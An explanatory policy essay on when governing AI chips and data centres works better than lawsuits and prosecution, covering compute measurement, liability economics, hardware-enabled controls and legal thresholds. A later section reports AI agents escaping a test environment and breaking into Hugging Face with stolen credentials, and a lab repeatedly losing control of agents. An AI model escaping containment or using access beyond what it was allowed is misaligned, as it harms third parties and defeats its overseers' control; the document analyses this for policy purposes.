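# When Governing Computing Power Works Better Than Conventional Enforcement

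## What compute governance is and what it is compared with

Compute governance means using control over, or knowledge of, chips and data centres to govern how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" means the computing power that trains and runs AI models, and the chips that supply it. Governments already practise compute governance in several forms. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, for example, and both the US and Britain have public programmes that give academic researchers time on AI hardware. The more familiar way to deal with a harmful technology is to let people use it and then bring criminal charges, regulators' fines or lawsuits against those who cause harm.

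### Training, inference and the machines behind them

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, a developer's computers repeatedly adjust these numbers while processing huge amounts of data. Inference means running the finished model. Someone sends a question, and the computers use the trained parameters to produce an answer or an action.

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development. Training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Answering one question takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, and a few dozen chips may be enough to run one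 copy of a large model, but serving many users takes far more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its compute in 2025 about evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training.

AI chips are processors that perform many simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type first developed to render images, though Google designs its own kind, the TPU. Operators install thousands of these chips in data centres, which are industrial buildings with large power supplies, cooling and fast internal networks. Many AI developers own few chips or none and rely on cloud rental, paying another company for time on its chips and using them over the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware this way, from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and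 CoreWeave.

### Four properties and three uses

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out the standard case for governing this hardware. It compares compute with the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Anyone can copy published data or a published algorithm at almost no cost, and the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. A chip, however, is a physical object that nobody else can use while one person is using its full capacity. The paper then names four properties that make compute governable.

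Computing power is detectable, at least in bulk. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues gave the example of a 20,000-chip cluster that drew more than 25 megawatts. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), at New Carlisle, had about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in operation by November 2026, more than the average draw of the city of San Diego. Facilities of that size need permits and are visible in satellite images, but the images do not show what the computers are doing, and a determined owner could put a smaller site underground.

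Compute is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, most crudely by unplugging the network cable. It is also quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and each type has a known speed. President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which the Trump administration has since repealed, relied on this. It required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and owners to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at full speed, would take 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the training threshold.

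The last property is a concentrated supply chain. According to *Mapping AI Policy*, a 2026 primer for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI, Nvidia controls 80–95% of the market for AI chip design, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips. Leading chip factories print the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, all of which come from the Dutch firm ASML. Ownership is concentrated too. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Nvidia is less of a bottleneck than its market share implies. Epoch AI found that Google held more compute than any other company at the end of 2025, largely on chips Google designed itself.

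Sastry and colleagues argue that governments and companies could use these properties for three purposes:

- Visibility is knowing who is developing and using advanced AI, for example by requiring developers to report their largest training runs.
- Allocation is influencing who gets to build what, for example by giving universities publicly funded computing time.
- Enforcement is making people comply with rules, for example by having a cloud company refuse chips to a developer that lacks a required licence.

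The authors disagree about which such measures would be desirable, but they jointly recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and reserving controls on compute for risks that justify acting before harm occurs.

### The usual course

Most law acts after harm has occurred, which lawyers call ex post enforcement. Action taken before harm is called ex ante. When someone breaks into a computer network, for example, prosecutors bring charges, which in the US can lead to up to ten years in prison. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, built its database from billions of photographs taken from social media without people's consent. It was sued under state privacy laws and settled for $50 million.

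In practice the two overlap. The prospect of prison or damages deters some people from acting, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that the certainty of punishment matters far more for deterrence than its severity. Control over compute can also support ex post enforcement. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that a cloud company's records can help investigators identify who built or ran a system that did damage, and that the company can close the account of a customer who broke the rules.

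Still, conventional enforcement and ex ante rules burden different people. Conventional enforcement works only if someone can identify the defendant and a court can reach them. Until it succeeds, the victim bears the loss and has to seek compensation through a process that may be slow, expensive and uncertain. Ex ante rules impose costs first on companies, which typically pass them on to their customers, most of whom would never have harmed anyone.

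Rules on AI models and applications fall between controls on chips and enforcement in court. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Illinois has banned AI therapy chatbots. Many such rules also act before harm occurs, so anyone arguing for compute governance has to show its advantages over them as well as over prosecutions and lawsuits. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on the deployment of models to form part of any regime. They doubt that these rules would be enough for the most severe risks, because a copy of a model needs relatively little compute to run and thieves could steal the parameters of even a closely guarded model.

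### Who can see what

The Institute for Law & AI divides the path from chip to harm into seven stages, two of which are data suppliers and platforms such as marketplaces and social networks. A simpler version, with the victim added at the end, looks like this:

> chip maker → cloud provider → model developer → application → user → victim

One company can occupy several points on the line. Google, for example, rents out chips, develops models and sells applications. Governance depends on how much the people at each point know.

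| Link | What people there can usually see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Who buys its chips, how many and of what type | What the chips compute after the sale |
| Cloud provider | The customer's name and payment details; how many chips the customer uses, for how long, and with what power and network traffic | The customer's code and data |
| Model developer | Requests and answers that pass through its own servers | What people do with the answers; any use of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines |
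| Application | The setting of use, and often the individual user's account | What the user does elsewhere |
| User | Their own purpose | How the developer built and tested the model |
| Victim | The harm, though not always at once | Who caused it, and whether AI played a part |

Heim and colleagues found that cloud providers already collect identity, billing and hardware records to run their business. A provider could probably use these records to tell large-scale training from large-scale inference and to estimate how much compute each consumed. It could not tell what data a model was trained on or what questions it was answering without inspecting the customer's work, which providers by design do not normally do.

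Parties further to the right on the line therefore know more about what the computing power is used for. There are also more of them for a government to deal with, from a handful of chip companies at the left end to the users of AI products at the right, of whom OpenAI alone has roughly one billion.

### Acting on capabilities, on harm or on the response

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, arrange the options by the stage of misuse at which they apply. They define misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, which excludes accidents. Their Misuse Chain has three steps: somebody acquires the capabilities and carries out the misuse, the misuse causes harm, and society responds.

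Fake pornographic images of real people show how the steps differ. A developer can act on capabilities by removing sexual images from an image generator's training data. A social network can act on the harm by detecting and removing the fake images. Prosecutors and courts can respond by punishing whoever made or shared them. Compute belongs to the first step, along with other capabilities such as access to a finished model, data, expertise and non-AI resources like the chemicals needed to make a toxin from its design.

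Any of these measures may also obstruct legitimate activity, a problem that Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They express it as a product of two ratios. The value ratio compares the total harm of the misuses with the total benefit of the legitimate uses:

> value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)

The targetedness ratio compares how hard the measure falls on each:

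> targetedness ratio = (share of misuses it catches ÷ share of legitimate uses it catches) × (average effect on those misuses ÷ average effect on those uses)

If the product is above 1, the harm the measure prevents is greater than the benefit it blocks. In an invented example, there is one misuse for every 1,000 legitimate uses, and each misuse does 100 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good, so the value ratio is 0.1. A restriction that stops the same share of misuses and legitimate uses has a targetedness ratio of 1, so the benefit it blocks is ten times the harm it prevents. A filter that stops 90% of misuses and 3% of legitimate uses has a targetedness ratio of 30, which raises the product to 3.

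This is largely why societies prefer to act late. A restriction on capabilities applies before the act, when few of the relevant facts exist yet. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of someone who asks a chatbot for the most effective ways to hack a particular network. The person may be a criminal or a security specialist whose job is to find the network's weaknesses, and the developer often cannot tell which. Investigators can later look at what the person produced and how they used it. Law enforcement therefore puts more effort into finding and punishing crimes than into pre-empting them.

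Anderljung and Hazell name several exceptions. Internet providers block or slow traffic to piracy sites. Commercial drones come with geofences, virtual boundaries at which the drone warns its operator and hovers in place. International treaties govern the development, possession and use of chemical and biological weapons, and states also restrict many chemical weapon precursors. These measures do little to restrict ordinary users, since drones can still fly elsewhere and hardly anyone has a lawful use for a nerve agent.

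AI chips are a less obvious candidate, because the same hardware serves medical research, climate modelling, surveillance and weapons development. The Institute for Law & AI still thinks controls on them can be useful where people can recognise a harm with little context, where the harm is diffuse, or where those responsible are abroad and out of reach. The question is for which harms, if any, controlling compute works better than finding and penalising the people responsible, without placing an unacceptable burden on other users.

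## Three conditions that favour acting on compute

Legal economists compared prevention with punishment long before anyone proposed governing AI chips. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gives the example of a reservoir that people might pollute. If the police are unlikely to catch polluters, a fence may protect the water better than the threat of a fine, and it may cost less than posting officers around the shore. By contrast, putting a police officer in every car to prevent speeding would be absurdly expensive, so governments fine bad drivers instead.

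A control on compute resembles the fence. The three conditions that the Institute for Law & AI names describe where such a fence might be worth building:

- Context-free harm: people can recognise the harm or risk from the computation, or from the quantity of compute, without knowing who is using it or why.
- Diffuse harm: the harm falls on so many people that few victims find it worth pursuing.
- Foreign actors: the people responsible live beyond the reach of the victims' courts and police, but depend on chips or cloud services that the victims' government can reach.

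Diffuse harm and foreign actors are reasons penalties fail, while context-free harm is a reason a control on chips might succeed without obstructing everyone else. The distinction matters because the failure of penalties does not by itself justify a control, which might fail just as badly or stop far more good than harm.

### Why penalties fail

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) names four factors that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules control a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible can pay for the harm, whether that person might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

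Differences in knowledge are usually a reason to rely on the courts, because developers and users of AI know more about their own activities than officials do, and a court that rules after the event can see what harm occurred. Regulating in advance has the advantage when the state knows more than the public. Shavell's example is an insecticide that only the government knows to cause cancer, though he adds that the government could simply tell people.

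Either lawsuits or safety rules can be cheaper overall. Lawsuits are needed only after harm occurs, whereas a safety rule applies to everyone all the time, but each lawsuit is expensive. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, cites estimates that only about half of the money awarded in American injury suits reaches the victims, compared with 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

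Inability to pay and escape from suit weaken conventional enforcement most directly, and a simple inequality captures both. A person who cares only about money will refrain from a harmful act if

> p × min(F, W) > g

Here p is the chance of a penalty, F is the fine, W is the person's wealth and g is the gain from the act. A court cannot collect more than the person owns, so the most it can collect is min(F, W), the smaller of the fine and the person's wealth.

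Suppose someone takes $2 from each of a million people, a gain of $2 million. If the chance of being fined is 10%, the fine has to exceed $20 million to deter them. But if they own only $3 million, including the proceeds, the expected fine is at most $300,000, which is too low to deter them. Either the chance of a penalty has to rise above two-thirds, or the state has to threaten something other than money. Shavell would turn to prison only once fines have reached their limit, because prison uses public resources. Prison, like a fine, deters only people whom the police have some chance of catching.

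The same reasoning applies to carelessness. In Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, people can spend money on care to make an accident less likely. Each person chooses the level of care that minimises

> cost of care + (chance of accident × chance of suit × the smaller of harm and assets)

Society is best off when people whose actions could harm others minimise the cost of care plus the full expected harm. They take too little care if they might not be sued or if the harm would exceed their assets.

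Regulation has a different defect in this model. The regulator cannot see how dangerous each individual is, so it sets one standard for all, suited to the average. Safe people then have to take more care than they should, and dangerous people may take less than they should. Regulation still does better than lawsuits if the people it covers are sued rarely enough, have few enough assets, or are much alike. Usually the best arrangement combines the two. The regulator can then relax the standard somewhat, because fear of lawsuits makes the more dangerous people do more than the standard requires. Lawsuits add nothing only when that fear is very weak. For compute, this suggests fairly light controls alongside the courts, with heavier ones only where the people responsible have little to fear from lawsuits.

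Another option, between preventing a dangerous act and suing over the harm it causes, is to penalise the act whether or not harm follows. A city might fine a hotel that has no sprinklers even if it never burns down. Shavell gives the example of an act that brings someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 1,000. A penalty that applies only after harm deters only people who own at least 500, since 10% of 500 is 50. A penalty that is certain to follow the act deters anyone who owns at least 50. Fines for AI developers who fail to report their safety tests would work this way. A developer's lack of money is therefore a weak argument for controlling chips if officials can observe the dangerous act and reach the developer.

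Lawsuits are less able to deal with disasters, because no company could compensate the victims of a severe engineered pandemic, even if a lawsuit were certain. This is a good reason to reserve compute controls for risks that justify acting before harm occurs, as Sastry and colleagues advise. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a more extreme possibility, in which someone breaks a rule on AI and the result is irreversible or leaves nobody able to punish them.

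### Diffuse harm

When a thief takes $2 from each of a million people, p is much lower than when he takes $2 million from one person. The one person would hire a lawyer, but someone who lost $2 will probably not complain and may not even notice. Shavell mentions dispersal, along with the difficulty of tracing damage to its source, as a reason why people who damage public health or the environment may escape suit.

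Harm spread thinly across many people is a weaker argument for compute controls than it first appears. No single victim has an incentive to sue, but lawyers can combine many small claims into one large one, as they did against Clearview AI. A regulator or prosecutor can also add up the losses and act for all the victims.

A public enforcer still has to find the culprit. Shavell points out that private lawsuits work well when victims know who harmed them, because society can then use that knowledge cheaply. When victims do not know, somebody has to pay for an investigation, and the most useful information may be at a bank, a telephone company or a social network rather than a data centre. Diffuse harm is therefore a reason to intervene before a case reaches court, but it favours acting on compute only if chips are a better place to intervene than these alternatives.

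### Foreign actors

A court judgment has little effect if the defendant lives in a country that will not enforce it. W in the deterrence inequality is then only the wealth a court can seize, which may be nothing. The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argue in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) that governments still control much of what foreigners do online, because they can act on local intermediaries such as internet providers, search engines and banks. For example, an American state may be unable to prosecute a gambling site in the Caribbean, but it can press American banks to stop processing payments to it.

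Chips and cloud services can give a government similar influence over foreign AI developers. The company that made the chips or owns the data centre may have staff and assets in that government's country, even when the developer has neither there.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) notes that threats do not deter terrorist organisations, which are indifferent to punishment, or powerful states, which can resist it. It proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can check, and if necessary block, what the chip does. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explains that the power to block matters because a device that only reports chip use still relies on someone to punish violations, and the actors most likely to misuse AI are also the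 least likely to yield to sanctions. A block on the chip itself would work even if nobody knew where the chip was. However, it is uncertain whether such a case could withstand attack by a determined state.

Governments also need a reason to make an intermediary enforce rules for them. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out four tests for this in *Gatekeepers* (1986). The misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties must be unable to deter it. The intermediary must have too little incentive to stop it voluntarily. The intermediary must be able to stop it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer can find in the market. Finally, the law must be able to make the intermediary do so at reasonable cost.

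Cloud companies often meet the test about incentives, since they earn money from customers whether or not those customers harm other people. The test about alternatives is harder to meet. If one provider turns a developer away, the developer can try another in a different country, buy smuggled chips or wait for its own country's chip industry to catch up. Ball argues that each new control strengthens the incentive to build such an industry, and that compute governance will stop working as a foreign policy tool once a rival has one. He also thinks the foreign policy argument does not apply to a government's own economy, where denying people compute would make no sense. Foreign actors are therefore a reason to control exports and foreign customers, but a poor reason to inspect how everyone at home uses chips.

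### Context-free harm

If penalties fail, the next question is how much anyone can learn from the hardware. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip could detect malicious use. They argue that malice usually lies in what someone does with a result, not in the computation that produced it. As with Anderljung and Hazell's hacking question, a search for weaknesses in a computer system may involve identical calculations whether the owner or an attacker runs it, and neither the AI model nor the processor guarding the chip has reliable information about the circumstances. A trusted outsider could supply that information, but would then have considerable power over who may use the chips.

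Petrie and colleagues conclude from this that, in general, a hardware control can separate acceptable from unacceptable uses only to the extent that the computations themselves differ technically. Some controls meet this condition. For instance, a device could block large training runs unless the developer has a licence, run only approved models with their safeguards in place, stop working outside a permitted region, or refuse to process certain kinds of hazardous biological data. None of these controls depends on the user's intentions, but the features they detect vary in how closely they correspond to harm. A chip's location, for example, is at best indirect evidence of what anyone is doing with it.

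Purpose matters least for access risk, which is risk that rises because one actor holds a capability, whatever that actor does with it. Petrie and colleagues describe how it could arise between states. If AI can speed up AI research, the leading country might quickly gain a massive technological advantage, and its rivals might take military action to prevent this. They might do so even if the leader planned only to cure diseases, because they could not be sure of its plans and the plans could change. The amount of compute a state controls is directly relevant to this risk. Conventional enforcement can do almost nothing about it, because no court can try a major power for gaining a technological lead.

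Rivals might instead agree to limit themselves. Petrie and colleagues use a simple game-theoretic model to estimate when such an agreement would hold. The model assumes the parties can detect cheating quickly enough to leave the cheat with at most a 75% chance of winning the race. The agreement is then stable if the parties believe uncoordinated development carries at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and regard victory as less than 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. The condition about victory is demanding, because a government that is racing hard presumably thinks winning is worth a great deal.

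Governments still need some context to manage access risk. A government worried about a particular state, for example, has to find out who is behind the company renting the chips. Access risk also applies to whoever operates the controls, because the ability to switch off other countries' chips is itself formidable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) relays warnings that central control of compute could entrench existing inequalities of power, and that countries without advanced data centres would have little influence. One remedy is to require several governments to approve important decisions, but nobody has yet implemented a detailed design.

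### Weighing a control

Even a recognisable harm may not justify a control. A compute control is worthwhile if

> sH > fB + C

Here s is the share of the harm that the control stops, and H is the total harm. f is the share of legitimate use that the control blocks, B is the value of all legitimate use, and C is the cost of the control plus any loss of privacy or security. Without C, this is the comparison Anderljung and Hazell make with their two ratios. H should include only the harm that conventional enforcement would not prevent. Otherwise the comparison would count crimes that the police would have stopped anyway as a benefit of the control.

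If harmful and legitimate computations look alike, the control blocks the same share of both, so s = f. The inequality then becomes H > B + C/s, so the harm has to exceed the value of all legitimate uses combined. The table gives invented figures in billions of dollars. Legitimate use is worth 10 in every row, and the control costs 0.05.

| Case | s | f | Harm stopped | Benefit blocked plus cost | Worthwhile? |
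|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harm (H = 1), blunt control | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 5.05 | No |
| Ordinary harm (H = 1), targeted control | 80% | 1% | 0.8 | 0.15 | Yes |
| 1% chance of a $5 trillion disaster (H = 50), blunt control | 50% | 50% | 25 | 5.05 | Yes |
| 0.1% chance of the same disaster (H = 5), blunt control | 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 5.05 | No |

A possible disaster can justify a control that hardly discriminates. But the last two rows differ only in the estimated probability of the disaster, and people who have thought hard about AI disagree about such probabilities by more than a factor of ten. The case for a targeted control is more robust because it doesn't depend on which estimate is right.

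C is easy to underestimate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the mechanisms that are strongest at verification and enforcement also provoke the most severe political objections, partly over privacy. Ball thinks that chips that inspect computations for misuse would be at best a compulsory security weakness in all advanced AI hardware, and at worst a backdoor for government surveillance. He points to the Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks, which exploited access that US law requires for police wiretaps.

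In 2024 Petrie and colleagues answered such concerns with an open-source design for a chip that would enforce rules locally and would not secretly report to anyone. This answer is only partly convincing, because they conclude in their 2025 report that early versions would probably need occasional physical inspections. Inspectors would need a register of who owns each device and where it is, which gives up some of the privacy the original design promised.

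### The harm has to need a lot of compute

None of the three conditions helps if a wrongdoer can do the damage on an ordinary computer, because s is then close to zero, no matter how recognisable the harm or how remote the culprit. Petrie and colleagues accept that their devices, like other forms of compute governance, could effectively govern only the most compute-intensive AI. Determined people will always find some chips outside the system, so restrictions on small computations would mostly burden those who obey them.

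*Small models, big threats* (2026) examines this gap through low-compute models that fall below the EU's compute threshold for models with systemic risk and can run on hardware that export controls do not cover. People have used these models, or could use them, to cause social harm. The paper acknowledges that limits on compute can keep some attacks small when reaching more targets takes more computing power. But the amount of compute is a poor guide to the scale of the harm. Someone who used AI to design a deadly pathogen might need very little compute and could still cause a catastrophe.

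A given capability also requires less compute over time. Ball expects any expensive AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, through better algorithms and cheaper hardware. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost about $100,000 in three years, which a small criminal group could afford. A control on compute may therefore only delay a harm. The delay can be valuable, but mainly if someone uses it to develop vaccines or repair software.

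Access risk is a partial exception. If the danger is that one state is far ahead of the others, it depends on the most advanced capability at any moment, which still requires enormous amounts of compute even as last year's models come to need much less.

### Should context govern instead?

Some critics think regulators should start from how AI is used rather than from the hardware. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, compare a large Ford pickup truck with a small Fiat. The truck is heavier and more powerful, but an experienced driver taking it through a city at 10 miles per hour is less dangerous than a teenager driving the Fiat at 90, so traffic law sets the same speed limits for both. They argue that, similarly, a small AI model in a sensitive setting can do more damage than a huge one in a research laboratory. They add that rules based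 on compute may push developers to move abroad or to favour efficient models that are harder to understand.

They would rather examine whether a model's training data suit its intended use. A model trained on records from North American hospitals may make mistakes in a rural African clinic, and no one could predict this from the amount of compute used to train it. Developers would disclose where their data came from, how recent they are and which subjects they cover. An industry body or a government centre could then issue ratings, much as the American video-game industry does for its games.

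*The LLM Mirage* (2026) makes a related criticism in the field of national security. It considers compute thresholds an unstable substitute for defining what counts as a weapon and testing whether a model qualifies, though it does not dismiss compute as irrelevant. It also concedes that developers can tailor their models to pass tests, and that a central testing body may favour companies with privileged access to it.

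The critics are right about most everyday harms. Frazier and Reddie's main examples are bias, unreliable answers, disinformation and misuse by ordinary users. Compute is a poor guide to any of these, and in many cases a court can easily reach the hospital, bank or employer using the model. Their argument is weaker where the three conditions apply. A foreign military contractor has no reason to disclose its training data to an American ratings body, and a terrorist group will ignore the rating. The comparison with traffic also fails for access risk, because a rival state may feel threatened by an AI system that its owner has not yet used, while a parked truck endangers nobody.

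Frazier and Reddie still accept compute as a rough proxy for capability in unusual cases, such as models for autonomous scientific discovery or the design of biological systems, and as a trigger for closer scrutiny of a model's data and intended uses. Under this approach, officials would use the amount of compute to decide which developers to question, and would decide what to restrict only after hearing the answers.

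## Very large training runs

The case for acting on compute is strongest for very large training runs. A frontier model, meaning one about as capable as any that exists, creates access risk before its developer uses it, so officials do not have to guess what the developer intends. Compute use is also a fairly good sign of who is building such models, because training one takes an enormous amount.

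### Why possession can be dangerous

Training a very large model requires thousands of chips, but the finished model can be stolen as a file. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Sastry and colleagues warn that the thieves might be criminal enterprises or hostile states, which are hard to monitor and have less to fear from legal penalties. A well-intentioned developer with poor security could end up giving them a dangerous model. Controls on compute help little after a theft, since a few dozen chips can run the stolen model. Before a theft, a government can use them to identify which developers will soon have a model worth stealing and insist on better security.

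The developer may also lose control of the model. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues argued that this could happen without a public release. They thought the risk might even be greater inside the company, where a model can more easily reach private code and data, including its own parameters. In July 2026 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that, according to OpenAI, the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

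The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted the company, and has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge.

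A rule about which models companies may release would not have covered these experiments. That is a reason to govern development as well as release, but it does not prove that compute is the right measure of danger. California mainly alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Another company could train an equally large model and test it safely.

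Possession also matters between states, because a large lead can alarm rivals. Aarne and Petrie think the most powerful models are likely to be the most significant source of international security risk. They accept that malicious actors could probably still obtain small amounts of unregistered compute under their proposed system, but expect the system to govern the most powerful models anyway. An agreement to limit the largest training runs therefore has a considerable advantage over a ban on some small computation, because it can still work if a few hundred chips are missing.

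### The comparison with uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare AI training with uranium enrichment. Enrichment plants turn processed uranium ore into fuel for power stations or, if they enrich it further, material for bombs. Developers use chips to train models that may be harmless or dangerous. Both processes are slow, expensive and possible to monitor. Nuclear inspectors track who produces the material, where it goes, and how its owners use and dispose of it. Controls focus on enrichment capacity because it determines breakout time, the shortest time in which a state could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. A government could similarly estimate how long a rival's known chips would take to complete an AI training run of a given size.

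Chips are in one respect easier to control than the dual-use equipment overseen by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting countries. Some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, while each kind of equipment the group oversees has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

The comparison between computing power and uranium fails in several ways. Uranium is radioactive, which helps border guards find it and lets inspectors verify what it is, but chips emit no such signal. Chips also correspond to the centrifuges that enrich uranium rather than to the uranium itself, so counting them shows what their owner could produce but not what the owner has produced. And enriched uranium has relatively few uses, so the level of enrichment reveals far more about a state's plans than the size of a training run does.

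The greatest difference between nuclear weapons and AI models is that a trained model can be copied. Anyone who downloads its parameters can use it without repeating the training, so controls on training cannot undo a model's release. Nuclear controls can go on working after secrets leak because someone with a bomb design still needs uranium, and Sastry and colleagues cite historical cases in which the design was not enough.

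The nuclear record is somewhat encouraging, since states have managed a dangerous and useful technology for decades and no terrorist has used a nuclear weapon. But those controls grew out of a series of international crises, and they did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

### The size of the run

Researchers estimate training compute with a simple formula:

> training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

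A token is a word or a piece of a word. For each token in the training data, the computers perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. They then perform about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the model, which makes six. A model with 4×10^11 parameters, trained on 1.5×10^13 tokens, therefore needs

> 6 × (4×10^11) × (1.5×10^13) = 3.6×10^25 FLOP

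Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, from 2024, took almost the same amount, 3.8×10^25 FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform up to about 10^15 operations per second, but in practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At an effective 4×10^14 FLOP per second each, 10,000 chips together manage 4×10^18, and the run takes

> 3.6×10^25 ÷ (4×10^18) = 9×10^6 seconds ≈ 104 days

That is 25 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at the cloud price Sastry and colleagues used in 2024, about $5.60 per chip-hour. The cluster would draw more than 12 megawatts for over three months if it used as much power per chip as the 20,000-chip cluster they described.

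A cloud provider would notice a run of this size, because one customer would be using 10,000 chips for 104 days. A developer that bought the chips instead would leave records with the seller and the electricity company. The run is easier to hide from satellites than it used to be, because 12 megawatts is now a small share of a large data centre's power, and the owner could run the training alongside other work. The largest known runs are harder to hide. Grok 4 took about 14 times as much compute as this example, so it would have needed about 140,000 of these chips to finish in 104 days.

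### Where the law draws the line

The example is above one legal threshold and below two others. The last column shows how long the same 10,000 chips would take to reach each threshold.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | What crossing it triggers | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force; the European Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 | A presumption that the model poses systemic risk, with duties to assess and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents | 29 days |
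| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 | Duties to notify the government of the training run and share the results of safety tests | 289 days |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A duty to report critical safety incidents; large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it | 289 days |

None of these laws requires a developer to ask permission before training. In Sastry and colleagues' terms, the thresholds provide visibility, and any enforcement comes from the legal duties attached to them. The laws also depend on honest reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no regime has an independent technical way to check whether a developer has reported its training compute accurately, or at all.

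The EU has the strongest powers on paper. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had and what they changed afterwards (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

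Uuk also describes an open letter that urges EU leaders to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market, and to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about compute. Capacity is a constraint, since the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

California relies more on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that SB 53 leaves companies to design their own safety practices and gives the state ways to check them, an approach that has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. Every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary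 of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Under section 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code, a large developer that breaks these rules or its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

In an early test of SB 53, the state concluded that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's threshold for a reportable incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In November the Attorney General sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, asking the court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them.

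This lawsuit is conventional enforcement, and the conditions for it are good because OpenAI is a known, wealthy company that a Californian court can reach. A compute threshold adds little to the state's ability to punish such a defendant. It could provide earlier warning, since the lawsuit came four months after the attack and the developer learned of the attack from the victim. But SB 53 defined an incident too narrowly to produce that warning, and changing the compute threshold would not have helped.

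### Ways around a threshold

Better algorithms weaken any fixed threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After two years, a developer could match the model in the example in the same 104 days with about 1,100 chips at the lower rate, or with three at the higher rate, which would be too few for inspectors to find. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about thirteenfold a year, though this reflects the price of using models more than the compute needed to train them. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments would have to keep lowering their thresholds, and that governing compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

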